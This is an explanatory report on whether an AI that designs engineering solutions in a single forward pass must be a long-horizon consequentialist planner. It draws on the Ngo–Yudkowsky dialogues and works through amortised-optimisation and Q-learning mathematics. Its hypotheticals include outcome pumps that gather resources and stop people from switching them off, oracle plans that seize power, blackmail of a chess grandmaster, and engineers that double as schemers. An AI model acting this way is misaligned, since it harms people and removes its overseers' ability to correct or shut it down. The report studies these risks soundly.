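# Must an AI that solves engineering problems in a single forward pass be a long-horizon consequentialist planner?

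## The question and the four claims inside it

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether a machine can be very good at hard technical work without also steering the world towards goals. One version of the disagreement concerns a hypothetical neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples. The network takes in the specification for a bridge or a molecule and returns a working design in a single pass, without drafts or trial and error. Would it have to be a planner that picks its designs for their distant consequences?

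Small networks that work this way already exist. *Design Space Exploration and Explanation via Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Balmer, Kuhn and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2022) describes one trained for a planned footbridge in the Swiss city of St. Gallen. The team generated 18,000 variants of the bridge by changing six features, including the girder height and the number of piers. They then calculated what each variant would cost and how it would bear its loads. The structural software needed about 55 minutes for every 600 variants, or a little over a day for all of them. The trained network works in reverse. An engineer sets a cost and a level of structural strain with sliders, and the network returns the dimensions of a bridge almost immediately.

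Balmer and colleagues show how well their network predicts the performance of a given bridge, but they publish no error figure for the bridges it proposes. A more recent paper, *Neural-Network Inverse Design of SRF Cavities and Transmons for Bosonic Quantum Computation* (Yaker, Markovic and colleagues, 2026), reports such figures for networks trained to design parts for quantum computers. One network takes three numbers that describe how a superconducting circuit should behave inside a microwave cavity. It returns how deep to insert the circuit, what inductance to give it and how wide to make its metal pads. When the team ran the proposed designs through the full physics simulation, the circuits matched the requested values to within about 2% and the cavities to within about 5%.

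These are narrow tools, and nobody has built the general version. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) describes a model that lays out load-bearing material for arbitrary forces and supports, and presents it only as a first step towards general systems for physical design. Even that model uses diffusion, refining a design over many steps rather than producing it in a single pass. The general single-pass engineer is therefore an extrapolation from these tools. It would go directly from specification to design for nearly any engineering problem, including problems that no engineer has solved.

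### Terms

A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. A fixed series of layers transforms the input numbers, and the numbers that leave the last layer are the answer. Each layer runs once, so a hard problem gets as many layers as an easy one.

A policy is a rule, often a trained network, that maps each situation to an action. The bridge network is a policy if proposing a bridge counts as an action.

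A world model is an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. The bridge network contains a rudimentary one. One half of the network predicts a bridge's cost and performance, and the other half produces a bridge from the requested performance. After training, the second half runs alone, so the system can produce a design without running the predictor.

"Goal" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean a target represented inside a system, which the system uses to score its options, or an outcome that the system's behaviour keeps producing, whatever goes on inside. Nate Soares uses the second sense in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, where an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and past many obstacles. He writes that nobody would normally say a blender wants to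 blend apples, but we might say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

The word "consequentialist" also has two meanings. The term comes from ethics, but here it does not refer to a moral theory. Consequentialist behaviour means acting so that a particular outcome comes about across many different circumstances, by whatever mechanism. Consequentialist structure means an inner process that predicts the consequences of options and uses those predictions to choose between them. Soares's test is for the behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on AI risk, describes a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output", which sounds much more like structure. A system can have one without the other, so it matters which one an argument establishes.

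The last pair of terms, direct and amortised optimisation, describes how a system gets its answers. Direct optimisation generates and scores options when a case arises, as a chess program does when it examines a tree of possible moves before each turn. Amortised optimisation does most of the computation in advance, by training a function that maps problems to good answers. A new case then needs only one evaluation of that function. Beren Millidge borrowed this contrast from statistics and presented it to an AI safety audience in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Explicit planning is direct optimisation over sequences of actions, using a world model to predict where each sequence leads.

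The bridge network can be used for either method. An engineer who asks it for one design and accepts the result is relying on amortised optimisation. If the engineer instead asks for a thousand designs, runs the predicting half on each and keeps the cheapest, that is direct optimisation with the network as a component. *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "direct inverse design" for the method that produces a design in a single pass without iterative optimisation, but this report calls that method amortised.

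### Four claims

To call a single-pass engineer a long-horizon consequentialist planner is to make four claims about it.

1. The system computes its answer in one forward pass.
2. A search takes place inside that pass.
3. The system's behaviour is consequentialist.
4. Its goals are long-horizon, meaning that they concern states of the world well after the present output or task.

The title question is whether the other three claims must be true of an AI that solves engineering problems in a single forward pass. None of them follows by definition, because for each of the four claims there is a coherent case in which it is false and the other three are true.

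A system could have everything on the list except the single pass. For example, a language model might run a small search inside each pass, link thousands of passes by writing out its reasoning, and keep a company profitable for twenty years through recessions and lawsuits.

Inner search can be missing too. Chess programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Put the best moves in a table, and a program that plays from the table will win every winnable position however the opponent replies, including some where checkmate is more than 500 moves away. It looks up its move and weighs no alternatives. A network that had memorised the table would do the same in one pass. (Whether 500 moves of chess make a long horizon is a fair question. Soares treats horizon length as a matter of degree, and chess as longer than some tasks.)

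A network can search for ways to reach a distant goal without behaving as a consequentialist. Suppose it searches, within one forward pass, for the investments that will make its owner richest in 2060, but its model of the economy is very inaccurate. The investments it picks don't make its owner rich, so its behaviour doesn't reliably bring about the outcome.

A system can also have all the other properties but a short horizon. A robot arm's controller might compare several movements inside one pass and choose the one that will catch the ball, whatever the speed or angle of the throw. Its choice doesn't take into account anything that would happen after the catch.

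For behaviour to count as consequentialist, the outcome must lie downstream of the system's output. Without that restriction, every reliable function would qualify, including a pocket calculator, which produces the correct sum whatever numbers the user types. Meeting the specification therefore doesn't count for the bridge network, because that is just what makes its answer right. The network's behaviour is consequentialist if its designs vary in whatever way gets some later result to happen, such as the city approving the bridge or ordering a second one.

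The claims also come in degrees and can hold for only part of a system. The dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a spectrum from programs that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to algorithms that work out every action on the spot by reasoning back from the desired outcome. Programs in between have memorised more abstract patterns, so they can handle more new situations. One of the speakers adds that a single system could choose its chess moves by explicit look-ahead and its jokes by repeating ones from its training data. The question "Does it search?" may therefore have no single answer for a general engineering AI, which could search when it lays out a circuit and rely on recall when it sizes a beam.

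Millidge distinguishes search inside one forward pass from search spread across several linked passes, where earlier passes leave information for later ones. The second claim concerns only search inside one pass. A trained network that runs such a search for outputs that score well on some objective of its own is usually called a mesa-optimiser.

### Three readings of "must"

The claim that an AI must be a planner to solve engineering problems in a single forward pass could mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

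On the strongest reading, anything that can solve engineering problems must, as a matter of logic, be a planner. An imaginary table that lists every possible specification with a working design beside it is a counterexample. Looking up an entry solves any engineering problem in one step, with no search and no aim beyond the answer. Finding those designs would have taken an enormous amount of searching, but that search would be over before anyone used the table.

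No one could build the table, so the next reading is that planning is necessary in any network of feasible size. If a specification has 100 features with ten possible values each, the table needs 10<sup>100</sup> entries, while the observable universe has something like 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A real network has to rely on regularities that let a small amount of stored structure cover a vast number of cases. For one footbridge with six adjustable features, Balmer and colleagues got a usable tool from 18,000 examples. It is far less clear whether engineering as a whole is regular enough for that to work, or whether, past some level of generality, the only compact way to store the answers is to store a procedure that searches for them.

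On the weakest reading, a compact engineer that does no planning may be possible, but current training methods would rarely find one. Training adjusts a network's settings in small steps to reduce its errors, and it reaches some solutions far more easily than others. The evidence that matters is what researchers find inside trained networks and how far those findings apply to larger ones. A counterexample or a theorem about size would not settle this version of the question.

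Participants in the debate do not always keep to one reading. Soares writes that success at long-horizon tasks without any growth in "wanting" would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", a phrase that covers both the strongest reading and the weakest. *Context-dependent consequentialism* separates the possibilities more carefully. One speaker asks whether an AI could carry out a six-month research project without a goal that it pursues at all costs, and he distinguishes two replies. One is that such a system can exist but training will select against it. The other is that it would not last, because it would change once it reflected on itself. The second reply concerns what happens to a system after training, and it hardly applies to a network that answers in one pass and then stops.

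All three readings, like all the serious arguments, also assume that the system succeeds at hard engineering, a premise the four short cases left out. The investor with the hopeless economic model shows that search does not guarantee results, but this does not help settle whether results on difficult, unfamiliar problems require search.

### A limiting case, and where the dispute began

The most capable AI systems of 2026 solve engineering problems through long chains of forward passes rather than in a single pass. A language model runs at least one pass for each word or fragment of a word it writes, so even a one-page design takes hundreds. Many models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that they read back as they go and that links the passes into one longer computation. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study of nine leading models, uses the term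 "reasoning models" only for those tuned to benefit from extra computation when answering. Coding agents also run experiments, read the results and change the code.

Systems like these do much of their search in visible text, where they propose an option, find a fault and try another. The single-pass engineer is a limiting case that removes all of this, to test whether competence alone implies planning. It isn't a forecast of how anyone will build an AI engineer. A finding that it doesn't imply planning would offer little reassurance about present systems, because a network that does no planning within a pass can still be part of a larger process that plans.

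The dispute took shape in the autumn of 2021, in text conversations between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, with Soares as moderator. Ngo and Yudkowsky held the first two sessions on 5 and 8 September and continued into October. Ngo began by suggesting that an AI could be much more intelligent than humans, in the sense of understanding the world, and much less agentic. Yudkowsky's recurring engineering example was the design of nanosystems, machines built at the scale of molecules. Other researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, joined the wider series. Later readers of the transcripts introduced the single forward pass because they wanted a sharper version of the disagreement. In a note attached to the published text, Yudkowsky asked people who summarised it to report what he had replied to a particular point, rather than announce what his main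 argument was.

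## The argument that hard engineering requires consequentialism

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked in September 2021, Yudkowsky never set out his case as a list of premises. It came out piecemeal, in reply to whatever Ngo had just asked. Put in order, the parts that bear on engineering run roughly like this:

1. A hard engineering problem is a search problem. Somewhere in a huge space of possible designs are a few whose results score well, and solving the problem means finding one.
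2. Such problems break into many subproblems. Training will usually come across general patterns that handle all of them before it comes across a separate solution to each.
3. The general patterns work for other outcomes too. A system that can find designs that score well on strength and cost is close to one that can find actions that score well on something else.
4. So the first AI that can do sufficiently hard engineering will probably also be able to steer the world towards outcomes nobody asked for.

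The first premise can be written mathematically. Let *x* be a possible output, *f*(*x*) the result of using it, and *s* a score for that result. Solving the problem means finding an *x* for which *s*(*f*(*x*)) is high. For a footbridge, *x* is a set of dimensions, *f* covers the physics of loads and the price of steel, and *s* is high when the bridge is strong and cheap. Almost any task can be described this way, even adding two numbers, which nobody does by trying out sums. The premise therefore doesn't establish much by itself.

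The argument depends more on the second premise, for which Yudkowsky's evidence was mainly the human brain. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need training in many separate domains. Yudkowsky answered that people can design cars even though they have no brain region for it, as they do for vision and movement. He later thought he had been more right than he expected, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture than he had argued for and generalised more widely.

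He supported the third premise with an analogy. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars and isn't a few small changes away from driving blue ones. Nobody has to train it on blue cars, because the patterns that training finds for driving red cars also work for blue ones. The system may never drive a blue car, but it still could if something directed it to.

The comparison works because paint has no effect on how a car handles, so *f* is the same for both colours. Designing a bridge and manipulating a city council have very different *f*s, and a system with an excellent model of structural mechanics may have no model of psychology. The ability to learn a new *f* and then search it could carry over, and Yudkowsky traced human generality to this ability to learn new domains. He said that human ancestors got better at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and that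 the same genes later let humans build nuclear power plants, which had never helped any ancestor survive. This is only one precedent, though, and evolution differs from the training of neural networks in ways Ngo was about to bring up.

Yudkowsky's claim was about what training is likely to find first, which is the weakest of the three readings of "must". When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI which solves these problems "will need to be able to" search flexibly, Yudkowsky objected that hardly anything is necessary across all possible designs. For example, one could in principle build an AI that drives red cars well but is hopeless with blue ones.

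Yudkowsky also conceded that a "shallow mind" might be enough if the world could be saved by a machine-readable proof of one theorem just beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. This mind would have memorised an enormous number of fairly simple proof patterns by playing against itself. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but a wide memory and a deep search might make up for that. He wasn't sure it would work, but nothing in his picture of intelligence ruled it out. The concession supports the possibility of a single-pass engineer less than it seems to, because the shallow mind still searches. He expected it to need an outer program to direct the search, like the one in the game-playing system AlphaZero.

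Yudkowsky thought science and engineering were harder than theorem-proving for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the answers, whereas a computer can check a proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. And if it designs experiments, it is searching for set-ups that have particular effects, which is already planning. Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting how proteins fold, a task that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had by then largely mastered without anyone thinking it dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that the answer could matter a great deal. If the two tasks were the same in kind, a successor to AlphaFold might design nanotechnology safely. He doubted that they were, but he argued this only indirectly. He said that anyone who could explain specifically why no such nanoengineer existed yet would be able to name the extra kinds of thinking involved,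 but he didn't name them himself.

### Ngo's alternative

Ngo began by suggesting that an AI could be far ahead of people in understanding and well behind them in agency, by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He based this on how people train such systems. A system trained mainly to make predictions would by default lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, since nothing in its training would have rewarded it. He imagined an AI that learned to prove theorems by solving problems that another system set for it. It could become far better than any human mathematician without having any goals about the world outside mathematics.

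Ngo argued that intelligence and agency go together in people because of how people evolved. Their ancestors had to act all day to survive, in groups that rewarded those who gained power. They also faced a "genomic bottleneck", meaning that genes can't pass on what parents have learned. Each child has to learn about the world afresh, which favoured minds that could take up new tasks. Neural networks are trained under neither condition. Evolution also did very little to make people good at science. Ngo concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that reaches the same level at taking over the world.

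Yudkowsky accepted most of this history, including the bottleneck, but rejected the conclusion. (One reader of the transcript doubted the bottleneck, because most of the genome is junk and so seems to have room for more inherited knowledge. Another answered that selection has to keep every useful gene free of mutations, so inherited knowledge has to be continually maintained.) Yudkowsky said Ngo would keep overestimating how far an AI could get in science without the dangerous part as long as he didn't know what scientific ability and the dangerous part have in common. Ngo replied that ignorance also causes the opposite mistake, since people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed with that too. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see must also hear. Neither had a way to measure the bias he had identified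 in the other's estimate.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what GPT-3 showed. Ngo thought it could do various reasoning tasks while hardly being an agent, which was the separation between reasoning and agency he was predicting. Yudkowsky saw it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that what Ngo called its lack of agency was why scaling it up wouldn't lead to general intelligence. A single model from 2020 wasn't enough to settle the disagreement, because both expected a weak system to behave as GPT-3 did.

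Ngo also described an AI scientist trained on experiments that last hours or days. It might interpret data very well but lose track of its work if someone ran it for a month, because long-term memory is a separate skill that its training never required. Yudkowsky brought up Transformer-XL, a language model that by his recollection had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo said a tenfold increase didn't surprise him but a hundredfold one would, a little. The increase from a day to a month is about thirtyfold, which falls between the two.

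Ngo left open whether deep problem-solving patterns eventually bring real-world goals with them. Even if they do, he said, this may happen only well above human level, and AIs between human level and that point could do a great deal of useful research.

### Systems that only state plans

On 8 September Ngo brought up a system that writes plans for people to look at but never carries them out. The single-pass engineer is such a system, since its designs have no effect until somebody builds them.

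Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show. If it picks the ones that people will approve, their approval is the outcome it is selecting for. If it picks the ones that would work, each plan is a path through time to a high-scoring result. He said that asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist was asking for "nonwet water". He also saw no difference in safety between a machine that sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and one whose sequences a person retypes into an email.

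Ngo then narrowed the proposal to a planner that is given a hypothetical situation and returns a plan that would work there. He suggested that this differs from a system that is trying to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner was a coherent thing to build and perhaps a little safer. But he objected that training might not produce a planner whose goals concern only hypothetical cases, and that anyone could give it the real world as its hypothetical. He said the harmless version was a single line of code away from the dangerous one. Ngo still kept the distinction in his summary two days later, writing that the planner does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, because it doesn't choose what to say as a means to a goal of its own.

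Soares tried to explain Yudkowsky's view by saying that the consequentialism is in the plan rather than in the thinking behind it. For example, a plan that makes a start-up's owner rich almost every time someone follows it has to include ways to notice and correct for trouble, because competitors will appear and markets will shift. Such a plan would keep pushing towards its target even if it came from something with no goals.

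Soares's point seems right about start-ups, but it applies very unevenly to engineering. A bridge contains no contingency plans, whereas Yudkowsky's standard example, a self-replicating nanosystem that works in the open air, would have to cope with whatever it ran into. So the point gets stronger as the designed object has to do more on its own. Even then, it is a point about the object. The network that designed it could produce a relentless machine because the specification required one, without choosing its designs for any effect beyond meeting that specification.

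Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the same question that November. Shah agreed that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, but he still saw some value in a system that only states them. He argued that such a plan would end in catastrophe only if it were too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it was leading, and that producing such a plan would take a more intelligent AI. Yudkowsky answered that this was no significant improvement if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world, and that an AI whose plans were too weak for that would be no more useful than a rock.

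### Outcome pumps

The purest case of consequentialism in the dialogue is Yudkowsky's hypothetical broken time machine, which emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. It has no beliefs and considers no options, but its outputs would still tend to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, since those things lead to more paperclips. Ngo recognised it as a relative of the Outcome Pump, a device from one of Yudkowsky's older stories.

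A cat is a less exotic example and more informative about single passes. Ngo asked where in the cat the consequentialism is. Yudkowsky said that when a cat misses a mouse, small parts throughout its brain get adjusted, and next time those parts do something like looking up a stored pattern. None of them has to search for anything. They all push towards catching the mouse because earlier misses shaped them that way, and somebody who inspected the neurons one at a time would never find a part that contains the goal of catching it.

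That is close to a description of amortised optimisation, and a single-pass engineer could work the same way, with all the searching done in training. But Yudkowsky added that people do more explicit searching than cats, and that this is part of why people have spaceships and cats don't. So on his account, lookup may not be enough for designing rockets, even though it is enough for catching mice.

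In the comments on the published transcript, a reader asked whether anything that reliably brings about an outcome has to be a consequentialist inside. The reader used "outcome pump" to mean roughly anything with consequentialist behaviour, and "consequentialist" to mean a system with consequentialist structure, either in itself or somewhere in its history. Under these definitions, competent consequentialists will be outcome pumps. The reader understood MIRI to be claiming the converse, that every outcome pump must be a consequentialist, and pointed out that fires and black holes seem to be counterexamples. Perhaps the claim holds only for pumps that someone could aim at a different target.

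Yudkowsky told the reader to forget about consequentialists in that sense and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. He said one should understand the work before the engines that do it. Someone else wondered whether physics had developed in the opposite order, with people arriving at the concept of work by thinking hard about particular engines.

Yudkowsky's reply makes sense as advice about danger, because if an output would wreck the world, it hardly matters what produced it. But the reader had asked about structure, and the reply doesn't establish whether a single-pass engineer runs a search. Yudkowsky counts a time machine as consequentialist because of what its outputs do, so his argument can't also show that any system with such outputs contains a search.

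### The space of effective plans

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes an argument about plans that doesn't refer to the AI at all. Raemon presents it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue, so the wording is Raemon's. It starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and setting up something that pursues goals flexibly, because those help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people. Human values are complicated, and picking out the plans that respect them takes a lot of information.

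If someone asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan that cures cancer, the plan will come from this list of plans, however honest the oracle is. Raemon suggests that a careful researcher would read each plan and reject the bad ones. That works only if the researcher can recognize the bad plans, and they would have to read a great many before finding a good one.

In the comments, Ngo responded by keeping the argument's structure and replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument plainly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, but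 he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess. Humans need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but that may not show that machines would, because humans are also bad at chess by the standards of machines.

I don't think the argument as Raemon presents it answers this, though several people tried to. One said that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world, which would make chess safe and a billion-dollar company unsafe. Ngo found that sensible but asked why the line should fall there rather than at tasks half or ten times as tricky. Another defended the argument even for chess, saying that an oracle looking for the surest way to win might suggest asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he realises someone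 knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system would win more often, but said that a system can win very well without being that agentic, so selecting for wins needn't produce one that is.

The most useful reply for engineering was that chess programs are safe because their makers can fully describe the space they search. The same is true of the St. Gallen bridge network, which outputs footbridge dimensions such as girder height and pier count, and no such design could acquire resources. In a comment on the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Shah similarly asked why we should expect a complete outcome pump when there could be several, each drawing on the actions of one domain. The reply is weaker for a general engineering network, because one that can output any molecule or machine can output some that would be very active in the world.

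A second gap in the argument is that it treats the oracle as if it drew at random from all the plans that work. A trained network's outputs depend heavily on its training examples. If those examples are ordinary bridges and pumps, the network could almost never propose designs that quietly seize power, even if most of the designs that would work do so. It is unclear how far this holds for problems unlike any of the examples.

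### General intelligence as all or nothing

Yudkowsky based his argument on what training finds first. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay from May 2023, makes the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness and to probability theory. A computing system is Turing-complete if it can run any program given enough time and memory, and one that falls just short is much less capable. Probability theory follows from a few simple requirements on reasoning, so anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty has to approximate it. General intelligence might likewise be a single thing that works in only one way.

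On this view, general reasoning requires a goal because every step of it is a step towards some outcome. Without an objective, the system would have nothing to search for. The objective needn't be permanent, and a general system could take up any other. The essay then applies this to technical work. To invent a new field of mathematics, a system must be able to navigate unfamiliar abstractions, and that ability is enough for it to invent deception. Engineering is worse, because its problems are about the physical world and the system must know how to act there. The essay therefore concludes that any genius engineer must also be a genius schemer.

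The essay leaves room for an engineer that works in a single pass. It describes the language models of 2023 as huge collections of ready-made modules with blanks to fill in. Told that "vulpnftj" equals −1, a model can add 3 to it, because it already has a module for variables with odd names. It can't make new modules, since training made them all. But with enough modules, the essay says, this approach would in the limit reach full general intelligence, perhaps because there are only so many different kinds of problem. The essay objects that this route may be "ruinously inefficient". That bears on whether a network of feasible size could be such an engineer, but it gives up the claim that one is impossible in principle.

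The first critic in the comments objected to the essay's Turing analogy on the grounds that Turing-completeness is very easy to achieve. A computer with a single instruction can have it, and so does Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that updates by a table with eight entries. General-purpose computers have had it for decades, and the gains since then have come from better programs. The critic argued that people may differ from other animals in a similar way, through language and accumulated culture, with no special mechanism behind the difference. The essay's author replied with the example of noughts and crosses. Somebody who had forgotten the game could read the rules and see that the centre square is a good one before playing, and the author thought no animal could do anything similar. The critic thought animals also form new abstractions but lack the language to pass them on. After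 several more exchanges, the author suggested that they wouldn't get further without proper mathematics and experiments.

The dispute may not be precise enough for any experiment to settle. In a comment reproduced with the Shah discussion, Ngo complained that he couldn't tell whether "consequentialism" was a crisp concept or an evocative metaphor, and he asked for predictions it had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought advance predictions were the wrong test. He considered the concept more like probability theory than Newton's theory of gravity, and thought we should ask how we know that a particular system comes close to it.

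Some results would still force someone in this debate to give up a premise. Yudkowsky would have to give up the second one, about what training finds first, if a network learned to design working nanosystems from a mass of shallow patterns without ever grasping the wider world and the people in it. He listed this among the more plausible "miracles" that could save everyone. The all-or-nothing view would be damaged more, because its threshold would not exist if engineering ability simply kept growing, one specialised skill at a time, until machines were inventing new fields. Shah expects roughly that, with heuristics that get gradually less shallow until they amount to planning. He and the essay's critic would have to revise their view if a single new mechanism suddenly took over everything. Ngo holds that abilities which training never rewards mostly don't appear. He would have to give that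 up if an AI trained only on engineering needed just a little practice to become very good at manipulating people.

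## How training turns search into a single step

According to Yudkowsky, a cat's failed attempts to catch mice adjust its brain until it can catch one with something like a lookup. Training adjusts a neural network in much the same way, and the mathematics for the network is short enough to write out.

Let *x* now stand for the problem instead of the design, and let *y* be a possible answer. The cost of giving answer *y* to problem *x* is *c*(*y*; *x*), which is low where the earlier score would be high. For a footbridge, *x* holds the span and the loads, and *y* holds the dimensions. Direct optimisation solves

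*y*<sub>best</sub>(*x*) = argmin<sub>*y*</sub> *c*(*y*; *x*)

where "argmin" means the *y* with the lowest cost. There is rarely a formula for that *y*, so a solver has to approach it through many small improvements, and it starts again from nothing when the next problem arrives.

Amortised optimisation does one large minimisation in advance. The unknown is θ, the list of numbers that sets the behaviour of a network *g*<sub>θ</sub>:

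θ<sub>best</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*x*</sub> ‖*g*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) − *y*<sub>best</sub>(*x*)‖²

E<sub>*x*</sub> is the average over the training problems, and the double bars denote the distance between the network's answer and the best one. After training, the network takes a new *x* and outputs *g*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*). *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) calls a network "fully amortised" if it has no access to the cost function when it answers.

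Amortising means spreading the up-front work over many problems, so the method saves work only if there are enough of them. An engineer who would otherwise test 600 variants for each new set of requirements would break even on the 18,000 St. Gallen variants after 30 sets, not counting the time it takes to train the network.

### The amortisation gap

Millidge drew on variational inference, a part of statistics. Suppose a statistician has a scan of a handwritten digit and a model in which hidden features, such as slant and thickness, produce the image. She wants to know which features probably produced this one. The exact answer is usually too hard to compute, so she searches a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, for the one that best approximates it. Researchers used to run that search separately for every image. Around 2014 several groups began training networks to output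 the curve's centre and width directly from the image. The St. Gallen bridge network is a variational autoencoder, a type of network that came out of this work.

The shortcut has a price, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call the amortisation gap. In the notation above, it is

gap(*x*) = *c*(*g*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*); *x*) − *c*(*y*<sub>best</sub>(*x*); *x*)

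or how much worse the network's answer is than the one a solver would reach by working on that problem alone. They measured the gap by running such a solver on each image. It made up 48% of the total error on handwritten digits, 58% on pictures of clothing and 72% on small photographs. The rest came from the simplicity of the distributions, which limited the solver too. All these images came from the training set, so the gap wasn't due to unfamiliar problems. A larger network reduced it by about 17% on the digits and 27% on the clothing, which is far from closing it.

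The time saving is very large, though. In an example from Amos, also with handwritten digits, a network took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems, while a solver starting from scratch took about 8 seconds to reach answers of the same quality.

### Where the training answers come from

The formula for θ<sub>best</sub> assumes the best answers are already available. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* treats obtaining them as the main difficulty, and there are several ways around it.

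People sometimes supply the answers for training, as when they label photographs. In engineering, a conventional solver can supply them, and the network learns to imitate the solver. Amos warns that imitation can fail when a problem has more than one good answer. Suppose a bridge needs one pier that can stand on either bank but not in the middle of the river. If half the training examples use the left bank and half use the right, the answer with the smallest average squared error is the middle of the river.

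One remedy is to leave out the answers and train on the cost itself:

θ<sub>best</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*x*</sub> *c*(*g*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*); *x*)

No solver runs at any point here, so the search happens in the training steps. Amos illustrates this with a training set of only one problem and a "network" that ignores its input and outputs θ. Each training step then improves θ exactly as a gradient-based solver would improve the answer. With many problems, the steps are of the same kind, but they improve parameters that all the problems share.

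That method requires a cost function with a computable slope, and a robot in a building doesn't have one. It can only act and see what reward follows. Reinforcement learning handles such cases, and its "model-free" methods don't need to learn the rules of the environment. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) divides these methods into two main families. Value-based methods learn how much reward to expect from each action, while policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, making actions more likely if they led to reward.

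A designer can also build some direct optimisation into the network. Amos calls a model "semi-amortised" if it uses the cost function while answering, for example by making a first guess and then improving it over a fixed number of steps. So an answer that comes from a single network may still involve search. An ordinary network isn't designed with such steps, and whether training can produce something similar is a separate question.

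### Two routes

A system can act on distant consequences without looking ahead. Suppose a robot stands at a junction where route A gives a reward of 10 on the third step and route B gives the same reward on the fifth. The discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the reward's value by a tenth. From the junction, A is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and B is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.561.

A planner gets these values by following each route in its model of the building. A robot with a table of Q-values gets them by walking. The table has one entry for each action in each place, and every entry starts at zero. After each step, the robot replaces the entry for the action it has just taken:

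*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + 0.9 × max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s* is the place the robot left, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s*′ the place where it arrived. On the first trip down route A, only the last step earns a reward, so only that step's entry changes, to 10. On the second trip, the middle step leads to a place with an entry of 10, so its own entry becomes 9. On the third trip, the entry at the junction becomes 8.1. Route B needs five trips to update its entry at the junction. After that, the robot compares the two entries at the junction and takes the route with the larger one, as the planner would. It never considers what lies along either route, because training has already stored each route's value at the junction.

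In an online argument about whether only planners count as "consequentialist", one participant asked what a Q-value is if not "anticipated consequences". That person called the whole table of Q-values an implicit plan, since each entry leads the robot to a place where another entry applies, and said such a plan can include early sacrifices for later gains. The other participant replied that a table is hardly consequentialist in most situations, because it can't explore new branches of the future as a planner can.

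I think both are right, but about different things. The table's behaviour is consequentialist wherever its entries are accurate. The table also meets the definition of consequentialist structure in a thin sense, because the robot uses its predictions of what will follow to choose. But each prediction is a single number, with no record of the events it stands for. A policy-gradient method could remove even these predictions, leaving a rule that outputs "A" without assigning a value to either route. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare agents of this kind to fast, habitual human thinking, and planners to slow, deliberate thinking.

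Suppose a barrier now closes route A just beyond the junction, and the table is not updated. A planner with an up-to-date map calculates that A is worth 0 and B is worth 6.561, so it takes B. The table still lists 8.1 for A, so the robot using it takes A and walks into the barrier.

It is tempting to conclude that adapting to the closure requires planning. However, the table fails because its only input is the robot's position, which is the same whether A is open or closed. Suppose a network also receives a map, in which *a* is 1 if route A is open and 0 if it is closed, and *b* does the same for B. Train it on many maps, with different routes closed. The values it has to learn are

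*Q*(A) = 8.1*a* and *Q*(B) = 6.561*b*

A single-layer network can compute these values, because each takes one multiplication. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, it outputs 0 and 6.561, and the robot takes B. The single-pass policy now switches just as the planner does, but it still doesn't represent any step along either route.

The lengths of the routes could vary as well. The right choice is then the shorter of the open routes, and a network that had learned to compare lengths would get this right even for pairs of lengths that never came up in training. (A large maze is harder, since a fixed number of layers may not be enough to trace its corridors.)

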